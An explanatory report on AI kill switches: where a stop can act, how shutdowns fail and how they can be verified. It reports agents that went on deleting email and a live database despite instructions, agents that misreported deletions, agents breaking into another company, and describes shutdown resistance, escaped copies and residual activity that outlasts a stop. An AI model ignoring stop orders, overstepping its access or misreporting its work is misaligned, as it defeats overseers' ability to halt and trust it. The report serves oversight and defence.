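# Auditable kill switches for AI systems: how shutdown works, how it fails and how it can be verified

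## What is an AI kill switch, and what makes one auditable?

An AI kill switch is a mechanism for quickly stopping an AI system or disabling some of its capabilities, either on a person's order or automatically. A kill switch is auditable if its records and test results let an independent party judge whether it works and whether its operator used it properly.

A developer asks a coding assistant to delete old test records from a database, then notices halfway through that it is working on the live customer database. She wants to stop it, but "it" could mean the model, the harness or the agent. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete anything by itself; it can only produce a request, such as a command to run. The *harness* is the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tool calls and can end its session. An *agent* is a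 model that runs in a loop with tools, so it takes actions as well as producing text. Anthropic's documentation describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Lecture slides from UT Austin follow one step of such an agent through three layers of software. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out.

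The developer can interrupt the loop at any point, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But the agent may have started subagents, helpers that work on parts of the job in the background, and killing those requires a separate key sequence, pressed twice within three seconds. Anthropic's *Agent view* explains that sessions she started in the background also keep running after she leaves the screen that lists them. This isn't a defect, since people want long jobs to continue while they are away, but it means that "stop" has several meanings even on a single laptop.

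Each running copy of a model or agent is an *instance*. A company that serves many customers may have thousands of instances on rented machines, and it manages them through a *control plane*, which is the set of systems that start, schedule, configure and stop workloads. The developer's agent can reach the customer database only because it can use a *credential*, a key, token or account that lets software act on another system. If the database checks that credential at every command, revoking it would stop the deletions even if the agent kept running.

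### Stops short of a full shutdown

*AI Kill Switches*, an explainer for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down processes that it believes are contributing to a harmful event. The definition doesn't specify how much to shut down. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, but a broader shutdown also stops more harmless activity.

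Throttling, the mildest form, caps how fast an agent may call its tools or how much it may spend. The developer's agent would keep deleting, but slowly enough for someone to look. An operator can go further and remove a capability, for example by having the harness block delete commands while the agent keeps its other tools. An operator can also suspend a single session or user, or fall back to an older, trusted version, which keeps the service available while engineers examine the new one. Isolation cuts an agent's connections but leaves its processes running. Termination ends the processes, and the "hard stop" that TechTarget describes also cuts network connections and revokes keys. Some of these stops need no human order, such as the *circuit breaker* TechTarget describes, which trips when an agent exceeds a limit on spending or on its rate of activity.

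The software company MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls on developers to offer a range of interventions, from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination, and to let an operator redirect an agent without ending the whole workflow.

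The range matters because an operator without a narrow stop has to use a broad one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping dangerous machinery, describes a case from June 2026 in which the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, after training a filter against the bypass that had worried the government. Resumption needs its own procedure. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also makes this point, and covers safe resumption after an interruption that turns out to have been unwarranted.

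### From machine stops to AI

The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery. The International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops (ISO, 1996) defined the emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard to people, machinery or work in progress, and that a single human action sets off. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), adds that the stop must be available at all times and must override the machine's other functions. The red button beside an escalator is a familiar example. Anyone can see the danger and is allowed to press the button, and pressing it is usually safe.

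A chemical plant is harder to shut down safely, because an abrupt halt can cause the release of pressure or toxic material that operators want to prevent. Engineers long relied on relief valves, vents and electrical relays that tripped when, for instance, a storage tank overfilled. By the time Brazendale (1995) surveyed the field, programmable electronics were taking over these jobs, including emergency shutdown. The modern form is the *safety instrumented system*, which the trade publication Control Global divides into sensors that measure conditions in the plant, a logic solver that determines whether they call for action, and actuators that perform it. The system is separate from the plant's everyday controls and is commonly *fail-safe*, which means that a fault in the control leads to a stop rather than continued running. If power or signal fails, as Perez explains, the process moves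 towards its safe state. A safety system that runs on software is still open to attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers.

All of this also applies to AI systems, which present further difficulties. An emergency stop acts on one machine, usually in front of the person who presses it, but an AI system may run as many instances on many computers, and stopping one does not stop the others. Axios describes this as having "no single plug to pull". An agent can also hand work to other agents or schedule it for later. *Residual activity* is work that continues after the main system has stopped. The term also covers surviving copies of the system and credentials that remain valid.

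Much of what an agent does happens on systems that belong to someone else. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that a shutdown reaches only activity still under the operator's control. If an agent has already changed another organisation's records or sent information out, stopping the agent will not necessarily undo that. The party best placed to stop an agent may not be its operator. For example, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

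The remaining difference has no industrial precedent. Perez observes that a train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a sufficiently capable agent can form a model of the mechanism that would halt it and act to defeat that mechanism. Managers and engineers devised the scheme that let Volkswagen's diesel cars evade emissions tests, but an agent could devise its own way around a control.

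### The four events of a shutdown

Shutting down an AI system involves four events, any of which can happen without the next. First, a person or an automatic trigger issues the *stop order*. Second, the part of the system that must carry out the order receives it. Third, the activity ends, which is the *stop effect*. Fourth, someone shows from evidence that the activity has ended.

A shutdown can fail because nobody orders it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, security footage recorded other passengers walking by for over twenty minutes, and none of them used the emergency stop, although it was labelled. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone pressed the same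 button within about two minutes.

A stop order can also go to the wrong place. That same February, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was trying out OpenClaw, an AI assistant, when it began mass-deleting her email. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her pleading with it by instant message to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and she had to run to her computer. A chat message is only input to the model, so it stops the assistant only if the harness passes it on in time and the model acts on it, whereas a person at the machine can end the program itself.

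Receiving a stop command does not guarantee that it takes effect either. Kubernetes, a widely used control plane for running software across many machines, lets an administrator force the deletion of a "pod", its basic unit of running software. The *kubectl delete* command carries a warning that forced deletion does not wait for confirmation that the pod's processes have ended, so the control plane's records can show nothing running while those processes continue. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested for a similar gap in six popular open-source frameworks for building agents. Their controls imply that once a user has paused or cancelled a run, or its time limit has passed, no further action that the control covers will go through, but none of the six fully met that standard.

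Khan defines an effect as occurring at the *commit point*, the moment after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as when an email goes off for delivery or a payment request captures the money. This definition is useful for shutdowns generally. The developer needs to know whether any delete command reaches its commit point after she presses the key, and she can learn little about that from seeing the agent's window close.

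The fourth event is the easiest for operators to skip, because so many signals look like proof. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent has placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task, receives a success response, revokes the agent's token and sees its local process exit. These observations are all accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. The success response shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation, and the exit shows only that one process ended.

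Zhu and Wang therefore allow three verdicts, while an ordinary dashboard has two. A task's authority is *quiescent* if the evidence accounts for everything done under it and rules out any further effect within the systems that the check covers. It is *not quiescent* if the evidence points to something still live. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is *indeterminate*, and it does not become a success just because time passes.

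### Verifiable and auditable

A shutdown is *verifiable* if someone can establish its effect from evidence that the stopped system could not have altered. Lu also asks that the control under examination be unable to alter the evidence. For example, to check whether a network block worked, Lu's independent verifier examines a separately collected trace of network traffic rather than relying on the blocking software's own report.

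*Auditable* describes a switch and its operator over time. An outsider needs to be able to reconstruct who ordered a past shutdown and why, when each component received the order, when activity ended, and what evidence supported the conclusion that it had ended. The outsider also needs test results, because a switch that has never been used outside a test has no past shutdowns to examine. TechTarget sensibly recommends logging which switch someone activated, when and why, but that log alone doesn't show whether the activity stopped. Auditability is also separate from verification. An operator might verify a shutdown thoroughly but keep nothing that an outsider could inspect, or keep excellent records which show that the last shutdown was indeterminate.

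An unverified stop is dangerous because people act on the belief that the harm has ended. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the staff did not know that the reactor was losing coolant. They did not replace the water, and the upper part of the core overheated. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, lists the lack of a position indicator on the valve among the root causes, and adds that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. In effect, the instruments showed that the valve had been commanded to close, when the operators needed to know whether it had closed. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI agent has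 stopped may likewise reconnect a network or send the incident team home, whereas a visible failure would at least keep people looking for the problem.

### Two separate problems

Whether the switch works is an engineering question. A shutdown order must reach every instance, delegated task and credential, and someone must be able to prove that it did. This would be a problem even if no AI system ever objected to being shut down, because a model that stops immediately when told to can't then cancel a job it queued an hour earlier.

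Three terms describe whether a system's behaviour lets the switch work. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, including shutdown, without resisting or manipulating those who correct it. Theorists disagree about how far design can secure it. In machine-learning research, *interruptibility* is the narrower property that interruptions do not teach a learning system to avoid or seek them. The Singapore Consensus uses the word more broadly, for operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent without the agent tampering with the controls. *Shutdown resistance* is observed behaviour in which a model continues, delays or interferes after being told to stop. The term does not imply any motive. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests for shutdown resistance by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded agent run.

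A model's willingness to shut down does not make up for a poor switch. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because it was told to by a stranger who had merely adopted the owner's display name. A good switch does more to make up for a model that resists shutdown. A model's output becomes an action only when the harness or another program executes it. Those programs are conventional software, and an operator can halt them by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Meeting that condition takes work when the agent can write code and use credentials.

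## What has to stop when an AI system is shut down?

Suppose a company uses an agent to match suppliers' invoices with orders and approve them for payment. At 14:00 the agent obtains a cloud token, a temporary credential that opens the company's online payment records for 60 minutes. It starts two sub-agents on other machines, one to read new invoices and one to update suppliers' bank details. It adds a job to the company's scheduler that will send approved payments to the bank at 02:00 every night. It also emails a supplier, promising payment by Friday. At 14:20 an accountant notices that some of the invoices the agent has approved are forgeries.

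When an agent's activity runs on several machines, a scheduler and a cloud service, ending the agent's process stops only part of it. Shutdown also can't stop an email that has already left the company.

### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by *intervention level*, from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the parties technically able to shut the system down there. An intervention owner isn't necessarily the system's developer. In the invoice case, the company controls the agent's process and the scheduler, a cloud provider controls the service that holds the payment records, and an AI developer controls the model if the company rents access to it.

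The table applies this scheme to eight places where a stop can take effect. An *endpoint* is the network address where a developer or cloud provider serves a model to other programs. The *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are stored in files like any other data.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What the stop does | How fast it works | What it can leave running | What else it can break |
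|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session or process | The user, or whoever administers the machine | Ends one conversation or one running program | Usually within seconds | Sub-agents elsewhere, scheduled jobs, live credentials | Unsaved work and half-finished changes |
| Harness and task queue | The organisation that runs the agent | Refuses tool calls and hands out no more tasks | At the next call or task | Calls already on their way, programs outside the harness | Other agents that share the queue |
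| Tool credentials | Identity administrators, or the service that issued the credential | Makes other systems reject the agent's requests | At the next request if the service checks for revocation, otherwise at expiry | The processes themselves, and access through other credentials | People and programs that share the credential |
| Model-serving endpoint | The developer or cloud provider that hosts the model | Refuses requests for the model's output | At the next request | Scripts that need no model, agents that can switch to another model | Every product that relies on the endpoint, if the block covers all customers |
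| Stored weights | Whoever holds the files | Deletes or locks them so that no new instance can load them | When an instance next tries to load them | Instances with the weights already in memory, copies elsewhere | Restarts, and any later investigation that needs the model |
| Chips | The data-centre operator, and the issuer under a licensing scheme | Disables processors or limits the links between them | From seconds to the length of a licence | Work on other chips, including ordinary processors | Other work on the same chips |
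| Network | Network administrators and internet providers | Blocks addresses or closes connections | Once the equipment applies the new rule | Processes inside the isolated part | Legitimate traffic, including remote monitoring |
| Facility | The data-centre operator | Shuts down a whole site | At once in an emergency, longer if orderly | Copies at other sites | All other computing in the building |

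A stop in the harness takes effect between an agent's steps. Several companies sell *gateways*, programs that sit between agents and their tools and check each call. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single switch that rejects every tool call an organisation makes through its gateway, so open sessions fail at their next request. PolicyLayer, which sells a similar product, acknowledges that it can't stop a call the gateway has already forwarded. If the invoice agent's last call was to change a supplier's bank details, the change may still go through.

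The scope of a stop can matter a lot at the credential level. GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, has emergency controls for revoking a user's credentials after a break-in. These controls used to revoke all of the user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) explains that an administrator can now revoke one type and leave those still trusted active.

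Shutting down a chip or a data centre can also disrupt other work that shares it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic for many threats for this reason. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a less drastic control, a limit on the connections between chips. This would hamper a training run spread over thousands of chips but have little effect on an agent whose model fits on one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against housing important non-AI computing in a data centre that someone may need to cut off entirely.

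Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. Finding it requires knowing where the incident originates, who owns the relevant switch and how to reach them. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider may only need to block an address or an account. Stopping the invoice agent doesn't require disabling any chips either, but it will take more than one narrow intervention.

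### What survives each step

The company's administrator kills the agent's process at 14:20, and it stops approving invoices. The sub-agents keep working because they run on other machines and each holds a copy of the token. For the next 40 minutes, they can still change bank details in the payment records. The scheduler will still start the payment job at 02:00.

The administrator could wait for the token to expire at 15:00, but that helps only if the sub-agents can't obtain another. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, has a manual "kill switch" for AI agents that handles new and existing tokens separately. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't get new tokens, but the ones it already holds remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

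At 14:25, therefore, the administrator blocks new tokens and revokes the existing one. Revocation works immediately only if the cloud service checks whether each token has been revoked. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, and would accept this one until 15:00. If this service does check for revocation, the sub-agents lose access to the payment records but keep running. They can still process invoices they have already downloaded, run up charges for using the model, and use any tool that takes a different credential, such as the company's email account. The nightly job is unaffected because the scheduler runs it under a separate account.

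Access of this kind is easy to overlook even when the user is a person. For example, removing someone from the central login system doesn't cut the connections they have already set up in software from the search company Elastic. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* tells administrators to revoke those connections by hand.

At 14:30 the administrator disables the schedule, so no payments will go out that night. That takes care of the process, the token and the schedule, but both sub-agents are still running, and someone has to find and cancel each one. The forged invoices are also still marked as approved by the agent. If the finance team turns the nightly job back on next week without correcting those records, the job will pay the forgers.

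Shutting down the agent cannot recall the email, and the supplier may already have shipped goods because of it. The company can send a correction, but a kill switch cannot help repair the consequences of what the agent has already done.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The shutdown was slow partly because the administrator had to find out what the agent had started. In *coordinated shutdown*, a design pattern Lu proposes, the system that hosts the agents keeps a log from the beginning of all the work each one starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the associated permissions. During a shutdown, a controller uses this log to find the related work, cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to modify the log or the controller. With such a log, the administrator would have had the names of both sub-agents at 14:20.

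Lu's pattern also covers *persistent state*, which means saved instructions, shared memory and changed configurations that can affect other programs after a run ends. The approvals on the forged invoices are one example. Another would be a note in the agent's memory file that a supplier's new bank details are genuine, which the next instance would read and might rely on.

The hardest residual activity to deal with is work that starts *because* the agent has stopped. Engineers often have a program send a regular signal, or heartbeat, so that another program can take over if the first one crashes. Suppose the invoice agent had set up a backup job to send all approved payments as soon as its heartbeat stopped, so that a crash wouldn't leave suppliers waiting for their money. Killing the agent at 14:20 would then have paid the forgers within minutes. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying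 to avoid shutdown. According to Lu, the controller must disable a job like this before it stops the agent.

Other choices about order involve trade-offs. If the administrator cancels the sub-agents while the main agent is still running, the main agent may treat the cancellations as failures and start replacements. Killing the main agent first avoids that but may destroy the only list of sub-agents. Revoking the token early cuts all three agents off from the payment records at once, though it may leave a record half changed. The administrator will also need a separate credential to clean up in the cloud.

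A sensible order for the invoice agent would be to disable the backup job, block new tasks and new tokens, revoke the existing token, disable the nightly schedule, cancel the sub-agents and finally end the main process. Most people would instinctively do almost the reverse and kill the visible process first. Following this order also takes time while the agent is still running, so the administrator needs to work it out beforehand.

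Lu designed the pattern for evaluations, where one organisation controls the whole test environment and can require a complete log. A company that uses agents in its ordinary business will find a complete log harder to get, because the scheduler, the cloud service and the model may belong to three different firms, each with a record of its own part.

### Switches that block an agent's identity

Some kill switches cut off the resources an agent needs without acting on the model itself. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, designed its Agent Kill Switch this way. MuleSoft said that killing an agent instantly revokes its tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on, and that the "kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". The company's announcement offers no test results to support these claims.

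MuleSoft's instructions for customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower mechanism. The switch works at a *model proxy*, a relay through which agents send requests to a model. Each request carries a signed token that identifies the agent. One policy flags suspicious behaviour, and a person reviews the flags and decides whether to quarantine the agent. If so, a second policy makes the proxy reject requests that carry that agent's identity. The agent then can't continue its loop unless it has another route to a model.

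The instructions don't mention revoking the tokens that an agent uses with outside services. The block works only on proxies where the policy is installed, so the instructions tell customers to install it on every proxy where they may want to contain an agent. MuleSoft's later announcement of the product's general availability says that a quarantine blocks traffic "across every Model Proxy simultaneously", which is best read as every proxy with the policy installed. The feature also works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

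If the invoice company had used this product, a quarantine at 14:20 would have kept the main agent from approving more invoices. It would have stopped the sub-agents only if they shared the main agent's identity, since the proxy compares identifiers character for character. The nightly job would still have run, because it doesn't need a language model to send a list of payments to a bank. If the switch revokes tokens, as MuleSoft claims, the sub-agents would also have lost access to the payment records, but the nightly job would still have had its own account.

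MuleSoft also says that a "Restore" command returns an agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze. The command may restore the agent's access and its place in a task, but it can't reverse changes in the outside world, such as an order that was changed or a deadline that passed while the agent was frozen.

A switch that works by identity can't quarantine an agent that nobody has registered. In a post about the product, MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 chief information security officers in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. If an agent works under an employee's login, blocking that login also locks out the employee.

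### Chips that need a licence to run

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a switch at a much lower level, inside the chip. Each high-end AI chip for data centres would contain a *security module* that checks whether the chip has up-to-date software and a valid *operating licence*. The licence would be a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If it lapsed, the module would block the chip from operating.

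The issuer can stop the chip by withholding the next licence renewal, so no stop order has to reach the chip. This makes the design fail-safe but can also make a shutdown slow. A chip with a fresh 30-day licence could run for another 30 days unless the issuer had a faster way to cancel the licence. Shorter licences would speed up a stop but would require more frequent renewals and cause more disruption whenever the renewal system broke down.

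CNAS was more concerned with smuggling than with runaway agents. Its licences would let the issuer disable a chip whose owner had obtained it in breach of export rules or refused a legally required check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adapts the idea into a "pause button" for AI development. Each licence would cover a fixed amount of computation or a fixed period, after which the chip's user would have to apply to a national regulator or treaty body for more. The issuer could deliver licences on physical media, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection. Forged licences are a major risk, so the scheme depends on how well the issuer guards its keys.

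Neither scheme could target the invoice agent alone. Letting a licence lapse would halt everything on the chip, quite possibly including other companies' work, but the nightly job would keep running on an ordinary processor. Chip licences make more sense for halting a large training run, or for cases where the data centre's operator refuses to cooperate.

Parts of the technology already exist. CNAS points to the iPhone, whose hardware blocks the installation of unauthorised apps, and to Google's remote checks on the chips in its data centres. But companies don't typically build such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS proposed reaching that level of security in stages, starting with a software update to chips for export. The next stage would be chips on which tampering leaves permanent traces, so occasional inspections would be enough, and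 the last would be chips that resist tampering altogether. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years.

Nearly three years later, chip licences for AI are still mostly an idea. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, reports that hardware enforcement still consists mostly of policy proposals, with few designs that an engineer could build.

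Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes the whole approach. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and points out that its processors also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Part of this argument doesn't apply to the CNAS proposal, which rejects secret back doors and would cover mainly data-centre chips. The worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because anyone who controlled the licence keys or stole control of the renewal system could stop a great many chips at once.

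In the US Congress, the main proposal on chip security has moved away from kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version that would have had the Commerce Department assess whether chips should include ways to degrade their performance or kill them. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) requires only that exporters be able to verify where a chip is, and includes a clause stating that nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch. The clause doesn't ban kill switches, so manufacturers could still build them.

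A House committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and by November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence act (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Even the feasibility of its tracking requirement is disputed. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who cosponsored the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). If the bill passes in this form, it will help the government locate exported chips but won't give it a new way to turn them off.

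### Copies on other people's hardware

A developer that offers a model only through its own endpoint can refuse every request for it, but it can't do this for weights on someone else's hardware. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them and run the model with their own harness and control plane. These copies don't need to contact the developer, so the developer has no requests to refuse or credentials to revoke. It can take down the download page or change the terms of use, but existing copies will keep working. If the invoice company ran an open model on its own servers, the company could stop the agent, but the model's developer could not.

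The same is true of stolen weights and of an agent that has copied itself to a machine outside its operator's control. Lu therefore emphasizes preventing escape.

Other people may still be able to stop such a copy. The owner of the machine can end the process, a cloud provider can suspend the account, and a network provider can block the connection. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that an agent which has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require both broad switches and closer coordination between their owners. Someone first has to find the copy and then persuade or compel each owner to act.

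Chip licences could in principle stop a copy whose host refused to help, but only if the copy ran on a chip with the security module. CNAS would put the module on data-centre chips and, at most, limited mechanisms on consumer graphics cards, which can already run the smaller open models.

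## How do shutdowns fail in operation?

An operator may control every place where a stop can act and still fail to stop the system. In the order in which a shutdown unfolds, seven things can go wrong:

1. Nobody notices the problem.
2. People notice it, but nobody decides to stop the system.
3. The stop order goes to the wrong target or never arrives.
4. The control reports success, but the activity continues.
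5. The main system stops, but work it started survives.
6. Redundancy or an automatic restart brings the system back.
7. The stop takes effect and does harm of its own.

Several of these failures can occur in one incident. The stockbroker Knight Capital had a series of them one morning in 2012, with no AI involved.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the firm's losses to SMARS, an automated router. SMARS took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill it.

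SMARS still contained the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had its own stop, a counter that added up the shares traded so that the code would send no more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS software and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the stop, but nobody found out, because Power Peg was no longer in use.

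In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the yes-or-no order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that ran SMARS, and no second person checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information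 never reached SMARS.

The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders carrying the flag now started it there too.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC (2013) later announced that the firm had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

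The missed server started the trading, but the failure to stop it made the error so expensive. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have halted the orders at any point, even before anyone understood the fault. SMARS was ordinary software that could neither anticipate a shutdown nor resist one. The attempted fix resembled a standard remedy, falling back to an older version, but the older version contained the fault.

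### Nobody notices, or nobody decides

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. The main monitoring tool raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The account also mixed trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from.

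Operators of AI agents face a similar problem when they tune their monitors. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who watch it or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. A late warning matters most when an agent takes irreversible actions, such as transferring money or deleting data. The operator may also be slow to learn that its own system is responsible for an incident. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents.

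Staff who notice a problem also need to know who should act on it and when. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, so its technology team tried to repair a live system. An operator can often stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it, though engineers naturally want to find the cause first. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when results went past a set limit, but nothing similar covered SMARS.

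Harmful AI systems often run without anyone stopping them. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. The analysis found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, the analysis also identified what was missing. This was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents. The 80% figure may be too high for AI failures in general, since a failure that someone stops early does less damage and is less likely to be reported.

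### The order goes to the wrong place

When Summer Yue's OpenClaw assistant began clearing out her email in February 2026, she noticed quickly and immediately decided to stop it. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the assistant's files beforehand.

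In the screenshot that Willison describes, the user types "Do not do that" just after six in the evening. A minute later she tries "Stop don't do anything", and then "STOP OPENCLAW", while the assistant keeps issuing deletion commands. It is unclear how much email she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

OpenClaw users could already stop a run from the chat, because its harness compares each message with a list of stop phrases and aborts the run if one matches. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, shows that the old list contained the command "/stop" and a few single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit", and that the message had to contain nothing else. None of Yue's three messages matched, so the harness would have treated them as ordinary text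 for the model, but "stop" on its own would probably have worked.

The 24 February version of OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. All three of Yue's phrases now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. But a list of phrases will always have gaps. "Leave my inbox alone", for example, would still go to the model as text. Looser matching would wrongly abort the task on instructions about how to do it, such as "stop when you reach January".

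A stop message typed into the conversation is normally just a request, and models do not always comply. Enforcing the stop outside the conversation works whatever the model does next, because it acts on the harness, the process or a credential. A typed command can also be an enforced stop if the harness intercepts it, as OpenClaw's does. But users type both requests and enforced commands into the same chat box, where they look much alike.

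A stop request sent as an ordinary message may also arrive too late. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw either passes a new message to the model between steps or holds it until the current run ends. If OpenClaw holds the message, the model would not see "stop" until it had finished with the inbox. Even if the message is passed between steps, a tool call that has already started will normally finish, as will all the calls in a parallel batch. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* warns that a natural-language request to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". OpenClaw's dedicated stop commands take a separate path and report the actual outcome.

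Those commands can also fail. All Things How, a computer tutorial site, says users often confuse "/stop", which ends one session, with the command that ends the gateway, the program that runs the assistant. OpenClaw also ignores commands from senders who are not on its list of approved accounts, so a colleague who sees the problem first may be unable to stop the assistant.

An instruction given in advance can fail in the same way. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the project was in a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody is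 supposed to change the live system.

The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to write to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Both measures work outside the conversation, so an agent without access to the live database can't delete the data even if it ignores or forgets the freeze.

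### The control reports success

Lemkin's agent also told him that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Agents can also make the more dangerous mistake of reporting success when they have failed. *Agents of Chaos* documents agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. An agent's reply that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has.

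Reports from ordinary software can mislead even when they are accurate. Zhu and Wang describe two services that check their queues during a shutdown. The first reports that it has nothing left to send, then sends a message a moment later. The second reports that it has received nothing, then accepts that message a moment later. Each report was true when it was made, but together they suggest that no work remains when some is still on its way.

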